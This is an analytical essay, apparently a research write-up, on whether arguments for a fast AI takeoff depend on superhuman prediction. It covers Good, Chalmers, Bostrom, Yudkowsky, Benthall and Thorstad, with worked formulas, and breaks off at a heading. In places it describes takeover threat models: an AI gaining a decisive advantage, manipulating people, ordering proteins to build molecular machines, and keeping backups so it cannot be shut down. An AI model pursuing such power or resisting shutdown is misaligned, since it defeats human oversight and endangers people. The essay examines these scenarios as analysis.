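# Do Fast-Takeoff Arguments About AI Need Superhuman Prediction?

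## Fast takeoff, kinds of prediction, and the test for a necessary premise

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to a few years. Some researchers consider one likely enough to plan around. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligent AI until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Others doubt that AI could advance that far so quickly, partly because they think too much of what happens is unpredictable and extra intelligence cannot change that.

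Heninger and Johnson (2023) make this case in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* using chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails. They argue that where nobody can predict better, "intelligence becomes much less useful". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue mostly from how slowly people and organisations take up new technology, but they also forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections.

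A fast takeoff could still happen even if all of that is true, as long as the arguments for one never relied on AI predicting better than people do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) grants that even an optimal reasoner "may face intractable prediction problems", but still models explosive growth in AI ability. So it matters exactly what is supposed to take off and which predictions that would require.

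### Takeoff, explosion, superintelligence

The usual mechanism behind a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. One AI builds a successor that is better at AI research, the successor builds a better one still, and so on.

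A loop of this kind can be slow or stall. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), some runs go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies out and further progress depends on getting more computing power. A fast takeoff in the model usually requires each doubling of AI ability to take less time than the one before. One of the project's forecasters gave a 30% chance of going from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs because the model now includes the time it takes to train a new system before a software improvement has an effect.

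AI researchers outside such groups have long been split. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked respondents about a short version of the argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this is broadly correct, similar to the results of earlier rounds going back to 2016.

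Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "far better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Because the definition covers only "nearly all" tasks, an AI could count as superintelligent while doing no better than people at predicting elections, just as it can do no better than a careful player at tic-tac-toe. If the definition covered every cognitive task, it would include forecasting. Superhuman forecasting would then be part of the argument's conclusion, and it would make little sense to ask whether the argument needs it as a premise.

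### Growing more able and gaining power

The term "fast takeoff" tends to cover two different claims. One is that AI systems become far more able in a short time. The other is that this ability turns into power over the world, perhaps as a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough for one actor to overcome all others. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) makes the step from ability to power explicit in laying out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasoning. On his account, an intelligence explosion makes a decisive advantage likely, and a separate claim is that whoever has the advantage determines the fate of the world.

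Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests mostly on the difference between AI's capabilities and its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can keep very capable systems from acquiring a dangerous amount of power. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the view as "a long causal chain" running from improvements in AI to effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI methods to progress gradually, but they say their main argument would hold even if those methods improved arbitrarily fast.

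Unpredictability could affect AI research and the pursuit of power very differently. AI research happens largely on computers, where a researcher who guesses wrong about an experiment finds out when the run ends and tries something else. Gaining power means dealing with rivals, governments, markets and physical supply chains, where some mistakes can't be undone. A critic could therefore show that no AI can foresee the course of a war without showing any limit on the growth of AI ability. Likewise, even if AI can improve itself without knowing who will win the next election, it might need to know that to take over a country.

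### Three things called prediction

Benthall treats prediction as part of getting better at anything, including getting better at self-improvement. On this broad reading, nearly every skill involves prediction, so the claim that takeoff needs it is hard to deny but not very informative. Three narrower abilities are easier to argue about.

Event forecasting means giving probabilities to future events, such as elections or wars. A commuter does it when she puts the chance of a rail strike next week at 30%. She usually has no influence on the strike and cannot rerun the week. Forecasting tournaments measure this skill, and AI systems have recently come close to the best humans at it, as the Astral Codex Ten essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes.

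Research foresight means judging which idea or experiment will work before testing it. A baker with ten ideas for improving a loaf but oven time for only two needs it. Her position is more forgiving than the commuter's because she chooses what to test, sees the results within hours, and loses only a batch of bread if she guesses wrong. AI researchers often call this foresight research taste. The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, and expects improvements in it to drive most of any software-only intelligence explosion.

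Strategic prediction means foreseeing how people and institutions will respond to one's own plans. A shop owner thinking of cutting prices, for example, needs some idea of whether the shop across the road will follow. This is hard because the other owner is thinking about her too, and may act to make her guess wrong. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation by limiting this kind of prediction, since even a superintelligence would struggle to steer someone precisely for long if it could not tell how they would react to what it says.

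Real tasks mix these kinds of prediction. A company deciding whether to build a new data centre must judge which research will succeed, whether the power supply will be ready, and how its competitors will respond. Still, evidence about one ability does not automatically apply to another. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast concerns elections and similar events. They also forecast that AI won't be much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Neither forecast bears directly on whether an AI can pick good machine-learning experiments.

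### What it takes for a premise to be necessary

A premise is necessary to an argument if the conclusion no longer follows without it, and sufficient if it secures the conclusion alone. Benthall says, for example, that a system's motivation to increase its own intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for an intelligence explosion, because the system must also be capable of doing so. Many premises are neither necessary nor sufficient, but merely helpful: they make the conclusion more likely or make it come true sooner.

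Superhuman prediction would help an AI in research and in almost any contest with people. To test whether a fast-takeoff argument needs it, one can replace that premise with "predicts as well as the best humans", leave everything else in place, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Simply deleting the premise would often be unfair, because an AI that could predict nothing could not write a working program, which requires anticipating what each line will do. With the replacement, the AI may still work faster than people, cost less and run as thousands of copies, but its predictions are no more accurate than the best human's.

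The argument in the survey of AI researchers starts from AI systems doing nearly all research and development. It doesn't mention event forecasting, and removing that ability would not change it. It does require some research foresight, because without any, humans would have to choose the experiments and AI would no longer be doing nearly all the research. Foresight at the level of the best humans is enough to preserve this premise. The feedback loop could then still run through the speed and number of AI systems, but whether it would run fast enough for a tenfold acceleration in five years is a quantitative question that the argument's wording alone can't settle.

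AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) mockingly repeats a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. This plan would fail if the AI were limited to human-level strategic prediction, so the argument needs foresight far beyond human level. But the same page concedes that few people base their worries on such a story, which points to a limit of the test. It applies to only one argument at a time. If a necessary premise is false, that argument fails, but another argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on better weapons or sheer economic output, may still succeed.

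Whether superhuman prediction is a necessary premise depends on the deadline, because "fast" is part of the conclusion. Any claim that the premise is necessary or unnecessary therefore has to include a date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that measures AI abilities, presents a small model whose median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. The note's author therefore suspects that extremely powerful AI would still arrive on a medium timescale without superhuman research taste and full automation of coding. Those two capabilities drive the AI Futures Project's faster forecasts, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031. If the author is right, superhuman research foresight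 is helpful but not necessary for reaching extremely powerful AI in the 2030s, and may well be necessary for reaching superintelligence by 2031.

### Scoring forecasts, and the error nobody can remove

To say that an AI predicts better than people, we need a way to score predictions. Event forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Saying 0.5 every time guarantees a score of 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions.

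Suppose the true chance of the event really is 0.7, and a perfect forecaster says so. Seven times in ten she scores 0.09 and three times in ten she scores 0.49, so she should expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She has made no mistake, and no cleverer forecaster could expect to do better. More generally, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

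The term (*q* − *p*)² is the error from misjudging the chance, and skill can reduce it to zero. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, which remains however skilled the forecaster is. If the true chance is 0.7, an overconfident forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 0.5.

Some studies use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question. The 0.09 becomes 0.18, and the perfect forecaster's 0.21 becomes 0.42. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which version each one uses.

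Scores also depend heavily on the questions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep results uncertain, so even a match between the best and worst teams might be only 90–10. Whether the United States will bomb Canada next month is more like 99–1. By the formula above, the irreducible error is 0.09 for the match and about 0.01 for the bombing. A forecaster who answers only questions like the one about Canada will look much better than one who covers sport, so a fair comparison between people and AI requires both to answer the same questions at the same time.

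It matters that forecasts are made at the same time because the "true chance" in these calculations is the chance given everything a forecaster could have known when she answered. A poll published the next morning can lower the remaining error without making anyone more intelligent. This makes it harder to separate ability from access to information, and an AI may score better just because it reads more than any human could.

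A large irreducible error does not by itself show that people have reached the limit. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly. In pinball, no one can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead, because the ball's motion is chaotic. Chess is hard too, but the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997, so human play had room for improvement. For event forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor claim both that the irreducible error is high and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". Suppose a set of questions has an irreducible error of 0.15. AI has almost no room to be superhuman if the best people average 0.16, but it has a good deal if they average 0.20, even though the questions are equally unpredictable in both cases.

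## What the best-known takeoff arguments say about prediction

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion descend from one paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes it in full. Good's paragraph starts from an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities and therefore at designing machines.

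Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers election forecasting, because forecasting is an intellectual activity, but his argument doesn't otherwise use that ability. His conclusion still follows if the definition requires only that the machine far surpass any human at designing machines.

The narrower version is also easier to defend. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best human forecasters are close to the limit, no machine could far surpass them at forecasting, so none could fully meet Good's definition. But a machine could still be far better than humans at design. Yudkowsky likewise thinks Good assumed much more than necessary. He imagines an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and running in parallel. He argues that this AI should set off an intelligence explosion if anything can, even if it were poor at charismatic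 manipulation.

Research foresight is harder to remove, because designing a better machine involves guessing which designs will work. A machine with foresight no better than the best human's would need another advantage, perhaps working faster or testing more designs. Good's paragraph allows for that, since it gives no rates. The reasoning would be just as valid if each new design took thirty years, so it cannot support a fast takeoff by itself. Separately, in organism.earth's collection of quotations from him, Good calls it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine will appear within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his reasoning about machine design didn't depend on it.

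### From one generation to the next

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), starts from the same paragraph and divides the climb into stages. The technology think tank IEET published a critic's account of one of his talks, which gives the outline:

1. There will soon be AI, meaning AI at roughly the human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
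3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing gets in the way. One critic complained that Chalmers would not define his terms. In the paper, Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

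The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one before, ability doubles in a little over seven generations and passes a hundred times the starting level after 49, which takes about four years at one generation a month. If each gain is instead half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), ability levels off about 21% above where it started.

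This calculation doesn't involve event forecasting, but it does involve research foresight, which is part of "the ability to design intelligent systems". A critic could therefore argue that proportionality fails because foresight stops improving and everything else in research depends on it. Chalmers would then need to show that gains in programming, mathematics or speed can compensate. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he again defines an intelligence explosion as each generation creating a more intelligent one, without mentioning prediction.

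### How foresight affects the speed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds the rates that Good left out. Bostrom divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. His argument for an explosion then runs:

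1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Once an AI does much of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence.
3. Recalcitrance stays low or falls while this happens.
4. So intelligence grows explosively.

Bostrom illustrates this with a system that doubles in ability every 18 months under constant human effort. Because a fixed effort keeps buying larger improvements, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Now let the system contribute effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and set *I* = 1 at the moment when it contributes as much as the people do. With time in months, growth from then on is

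$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\,I\,(1+I)$$

The 1 in the bracket is human effort, and the *I* beside it is the system's own effort. The *I* outside the bracket comes from falling recalcitrance. In this formula, intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18, which matches the figures that Thorstad quotes from Bostrom. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the formula can hold only for a while. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the *I* outside the bracket would disappear and growth would be only exponential.

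Foresight affects the quality of the design effort. An engineer who picks promising ideas achieves more per hour than one who does not. Holding an AI's foresight at the level of the best humans would limit that part of the quality, but the AI could still add effort by thinking faster or running in more copies. Bostrom's formula therefore has no need of superhuman prediction, although the growth it describes would be slower without it. (Later models treat the quality of research choices as a separate quantity.)

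Bostrom's timescales are more demanding, because he defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. An AI that had to find out what works by testing could run very few tests in an hour, unless each one was almost instantaneous. A takeoff lasting years would leave an AI with human-level foresight much more room for mistakes.

Yudkowsky similarly asks how much more thinking ability an AI would gain by applying its existing ability to improving itself. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. With the same *k* and no such delay, it would have doubled every tenth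 of a second. For AI, too, the pace would depend on both the size of the gains and how long they take to arrive.

His case for a very fast takeoff supposes four things:

1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its human inventors.
2. It can make these gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
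4. It can turn that advantage into enormous power over the physical world, starting from existing technology.

Exceptional research foresight would help an AI do better computer science than people. But Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence from random variation, "without foresight". He suggests that an AI could make less clever changes than human computer scientists do and still take off, because it could make many more of them and use each one immediately. On this account, an AI might not even need human-level research foresight to get started.

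However, evolution only weakly supports a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms to produce humans. He also takes seriously the possibility that semi-intelligent tinkering never makes progress with a feasible amount of effort, since mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, people would have to keep improving AI until it could do real computer science.

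Trial and error can replace foresight only where trials take little time. Suppose the best human researcher picks an idea that works one time in ten, while a superhuman one picks an idea that works half the time. On average, the human needs ten trials for each success and the superhuman researcher needs two. If the lab can run only one trial at a time, the superhuman researcher saves eight minutes per success when a trial takes a minute, and eight months when it takes a month.

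Yudkowsky accepts that slow experiments could hold back an intelligence explosion. Particle physicists and astronomers already wait for their instruments, and thinking faster would do little to shorten the wait. He answers in part that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data. That answer relies on something close to superhuman research foresight, because the AI would have to work out results that people can get only by measuring. His argument doesn't need that foresight if the gains come from software alone, as he supposes at the start.

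Yudkowsky's example of how an AI could turn intelligence into physical power also involves prediction. The AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular machines. The first step, called protein structure prediction, means calculating a molecule's shape from its chemical sequence. This is hard, but it has a fairly stable answer, unlike guessing what a government will do. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and the molecular machines have not followed. This counts only somewhat against the idea that they would soon follow, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool and Yudkowsky was describing a general superintelligence.

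### Premise or consequence

Superhuman forecasting can result from an intelligence explosion without having helped cause it, just as a child who learns to read will be able to read menus even if she didn't use menus to learn. This is true even if superintelligence is defined to include forecasting.

Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers" are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He places forecasting under strategizing, which an AI would use to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents, but he attributes the growth in the AI's capabilities to intelligence amplification. In his scheme, a system with only intelligence amplification could improve itself until it acquired the other superpowers, so it could begin as a mediocre forecaster. Benthall gives prediction a larger role in that growth.

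Prediction moves closer to being a premise once the argument turns to power. Thorstad sets out the case for catastrophe that he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky roughly as follows:

1. Self-improving AI quickly becomes superintelligent.
2. At that speed, a single project probably gains a decisive advantage.
3. Its AI has cognitive superpowers that let it impose its will on the whole world.
4. An AI in that position may well want things that are disastrous for people.

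Suppose the AI's strategizing is limited to predicting as well as the best humans, but it is otherwise superintelligent as before. It may still be superhuman at hacking and developing technology. Whether it can impose its will then depends on whether those abilities are enough to overcome opponents whose reactions it predicts no better than the best human strategists would. The limit on prediction might not matter if the AI's technological lead is large enough, but it might decide the contest if the lead is small. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI would have much of an advantage in long-term strategy.

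Some recent arguments for the danger of AI don't rely on superpowers. Thorstad discusses a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that relies on more ordinary abilities, including hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Such arguments can more easily do without superhuman forecasting, but Thorstad replies that Carlsmith must then explain in much more detail how these abilities could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

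Yudkowsky's 2013 paper discusses prediction when it considers what goals an AI might have. It describes a system that can predict how many paperclips each action would produce. Connecting this system to something that carries out the action that would produce the most creates an agent that pursues paperclips, and the better the system predicts, the more powerful the agent. But Yudkowsky uses the example to show that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, which is a separate claim from the one about growth.

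In the same paper he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and optimisation as steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He warns that this definition may not suit discussions of an intelligence explosion, where he prefers to talk about growth in things people can observe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. On that description, an AI that became more intelligent would normally be getting better at predicting something, but that could be the output of a program rather than the outcome of a war.

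### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The book's website uses chess to explain how people could know anything about what a superintelligence would do. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, takes Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. Its authors cannot predict its moves, because they would have to play at least as well as it does. But they can easily predict that it would beat them. They carry this over to the real world:

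1. The more capable an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do.
2. The more capable it is, the easier it is to predict that it will get where it is steering.
3. So people can expect a superintelligence to reach its goals without knowing how.

In chess, for example, the gap between two players' Elo ratings determines the share of points each can expect. Yudkowsky puts Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at around 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, at 3,202. Anyone can calculate from those two ratings, without seeing the board, that Deep Rybka 3 should get about 95% of the points against Deep Blue.

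It is a common mistake to conclude that an AI wouldn't win because no one can say how it would. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish wouldn't win at chess. The Stockfish example also helps explain why Good could expect an intelligence explosion while declining to guess what design principles later machines would use.

The chess analogy does not establish that an AI would have Stockfish's kind of advantage outside chess. People are confident in Stockfish because it has a long record of winning under the same rules, but there is no comparable record for taking over a country. Chess also has no hidden information or chance, and both sides start with equal forces. If Stockfish starts without enough of its pieces, a beginner can beat it. An AI that starts with little money and no army may be in a similar position, however capable it is. Applying the analogy to the real world therefore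 requires assuming that a capable AI can steer the world well enough to overcome such disadvantages, which critics dispute.

Also, the Stockfish example is about people predicting an AI, while the question about takeoff is how well the AI itself predicts. Stockfish looks ahead, but it doesn't have to know what its opponent will actually play, because it looks for moves that leave it well placed even against the best reply. An AI in the real world could sometimes do the same, for example by keeping backups in case someone shuts down one of its computers. But it could not list every possible reply, because people can change the rules or do something that no rule describes.

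Backgammon shows how far this kind of steering can go without forecasting. The stronger player can't foresee the next roll of the dice any better than the weaker one. But suppose she wins 55% of single games. She then has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of games in a 101-game match. So an AI with no special gift for forecasting events could still do very well in a long series of small contests, such as trades or attempts to break into computers, though with the same edge it would have only a 55% chance if everything depended on one contest.

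### Thorstad's objections to the growth premise

Thorstad disputes the assumption about growth that all these arguments share. He thinks rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

Chalmers says his main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average human in design ability and yet designed the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad doesn't say what they lacked, but research foresight is one plausible answer.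 If that is right, raising an AI's general intelligence might not raise its design ability in proportion.

Thorstad argues, against Bostrom, that recalcitrance has been rising. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put more research effort into each doubling, about eighteen times as much by the end of the period as at the start. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, because it happens as the remaining problems get harder, whoever works on them.

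Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, energy supplies and the physical limits of chips may all be bottlenecks. Better foresight could ease a bottleneck. If the slow tenth consists of experiments and an AI needs only a fifth as many because it chooses them better, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to fifty.

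Thorstad explicitly mentions prediction by AI only in his argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. He uses weather forecasts to measure performance, and never claims that an AI must forecast well to improve itself. The finding of linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points of Elo multiply a chess player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

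None of Thorstad's objections, then, is that takeoff needs superhuman prediction and cannot have it. Someone answering him might still bring it in, because better foresight would help researchers find further improvements. How much it would help depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a superhuman researcher needs two trials to find an improvement where the best human needs ten, and each improvement doubles the number of trials needed for the next. After three more improvements, the superhuman researcher needs sixteen trials, more than the human needed at the start. To keep up, foresight would have to keep improving with every generation of AI. Anyone who answers Thorstad this way makes superhuman research foresight a premise of the growth argument, which Good and Chalmers never did.

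## Benthall's argument that an intelligence explosion depends on better prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall argues that an intelligence explosion could happen only if an AI could rapidly get better at prediction by modifying itself, and that there are strict limits on how far it can do so. If he is right, even arguments for an intelligence explosion that never mention prediction still need the premise that an AI can rapidly improve its predictions. Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence, for example, has no term for prediction.

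### From Bostrom's formula to prediction

Benthall breaks Bostrom's case into eight propositions and adds a ninth. Five of the eight restate the growth formula and the step from rapid growth to a decisive advantage. The other three are that almost any intelligent system will try to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with most goals; that recalcitrance is probably lower for machines than for people, because of computers' physical properties; and that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values.

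Benthall provisionally accepts what Bostrom says about power and concentrates on recalcitrance. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, so he considers what happens if it instead rises in a straight line with intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{cI + d}$$

Here *aI* is the AI's own effort and *b* is the effort of outsiders, such as human researchers. The value of *c* sets how quickly improvements get harder, and *d* sets how hard they are at the start. As *I* grows, *b* and *d* stop mattering and the growth rate approaches *a*/*c*, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year. At ten units a year, an AI takes ten years to get from 100 to 200 and another twenty to reach 400.

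Benthall says that in this case there would be no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. The claim about risk depends on numbers that he doesn't give. For example, if the human level is 1 and an AI gains a steady ten units a month, it reaches 100 in about ten months, which would be a fast takeoff without an explosion.

He calls this "not a decisive argument" and proposes examining recalcitrance in particular tasks. He picks prediction because it helps with almost any goal. For example, a hacker has to anticipate how a network will respond, and a manipulator how a person will.

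Benthall's ninth proposition, which he offers as a conjecture, is that part of becoming more intelligent in a domain is getting better at predicting things in it. He includes the domain of improving one's own intelligence, and concludes that if prediction is very hard to improve, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion.

### The Bayesian agent

To find out how hard prediction is to improve, Benthall models the AI as an ideal statistician that follows Bayes' theorem:

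$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

*H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The prior, *P*(*H*), is the probability that the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. *P*(*D*|*H*) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*D*) is how probable they are when averaged over all the hypotheses. The result, *P*(*H*|*D*), is the agent's updated probability for the hypothesis. Benthall lists four ways in which such an agent could predict better:

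| Factor | What limits it | Can the agent improve it by modifying itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Yes, until the calculation is perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | Yes, until the program makes full use of the hardware |
| Prior | The true prior | No |
| Data | No upper limit | Not alone, because it must observe something |

In this model, the agent can't improve its prior. The prior is whatever the agent believed before any experience, and everything it learns from experience counts as data. Without evidence, it has no reason to change those beliefs in one direction rather than another, so any improvement would be luck.

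There is no such barrier to getting more data, but the agent has to interact with the world to get them. A biased sample can also make its predictions worse.

Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to predict better, and that it couldn't get either just by rewriting its own code. If both became harder to get as the AI advanced, recalcitrance would rise. He therefore suggests that people who worry about AI should pay less attention to algorithms and more to who controls computing hardware and stored data.

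### What a coin can show

A coin example shows how data can limit even a perfect reasoner. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins that land heads 60% of the time. An observer gets one coin and will call it biased only if the odds of bias reach 100 to 1. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from a biased coin as from a fair one, so each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A hundred tosses of a biased coin typically give about 60 heads and 40 tails, which brings the odds to only about 7.5 to 1.

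The average number of tosses is easier to find with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. If the coin is biased, each toss adds on average

$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

to the logarithm of the odds. The observer needs to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.605, which takes about 230 tosses. A superintelligence watching the same coin would also need about 230. A careless observer could need more, but no one who insists on the same odds can manage with fewer on average.

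Suppose the observer has learned from earlier coins that ten in every eleven are biased. The odds of bias then start at 10 to 1, and about 115 tosses are enough. This knowledge is strictly data too, as Benthall would say, but it halves the number of tosses needed for the next coin. An agent that has already learned a lot may therefore need much less new data for each new question.

### How close people are to the limit

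When Benthall posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere. Few people dispute that, and the limit could be far above the human level. Another commenter agreed with Benthall that recalcitrance can't stay constant, but pointed out that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, though at very different scales.

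The coin example makes the limit look easier to reach than it is, because anyone with a pencil can do that calculation perfectly. Most real questions involve too many hypotheses to check them all, so any real reasoner has to find good shortcuts. If each hypothesis consists of yes-or-no answers to a hundred questions, there are about 10³⁰ hypotheses, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would take about 40 billion years.

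A third commenter similarly argued that if reasoning were just repeated use of Bayes' theorem, people would differ only in how fast they think and how much data they have. The commenter added that an explosion is ruled out only if recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence over the relevant range, and that Benthall gives little reason to think it does.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why an ideal reasoner can be a misleading model of a real one. Classical information theory implies that no calculation can add information to data, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a calculation can give the observer information that the observer could not otherwise have used.

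One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of a game and became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games. An unlimited reasoner would have learned nothing from that practice, because the rules already determine the best moves. Mathematicians likewise learn new things by reasoning from axioms they already know.

The limit in the coin example still applies. AlphaZero could practise because it had the complete rules, but an AI that simulated the coin would only get back the bias it had assumed. Finzi and colleagues also warn that what a model learns from one source of data may not help with a particular task elsewhere.

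### Whether prediction can hold back the rest

If prediction stopped improving, Benthall's conclusion would follow from his ninth proposition, at least if one reads it as a definition. On that reading, an AI that doesn't predict better in a domain has not become more intelligent in it. But AI research could still speed up, because ten thousand copies of a good researcher can run more experiments than one copy, even if none has better judgement.

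Benthall counts speed as one of his four factors, but he assumes that hardware is fixed. His limit therefore applies to an AI that can only rewrite its own code, and much less to one whose developers keep buying chips. One commenter on LessWrong had thought everyone already assumed that a dangerous explosion would require better hardware or contact with the outside world.

The limit could still matter to Yudkowsky, who supposes that an AI could make major gains with computing power it already has or can quickly obtain. The limit would threaten that claim if AI programs already made nearly the best possible use of their hardware.

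How much one stalled ability matters also depends on whether something else can replace it. Extra engines, for example, are no use to a car factory that has run out of wheels. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four AI labs between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. One version of their estimate implied that it can, but another, which accounted for the scale of the largest training runs, implied that the two have to grow together. Neither version separates prediction from the other skills that go into research labour, so the study doesn't show whether faster work could make up for mediocre prediction.

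### Where an AI could get its data

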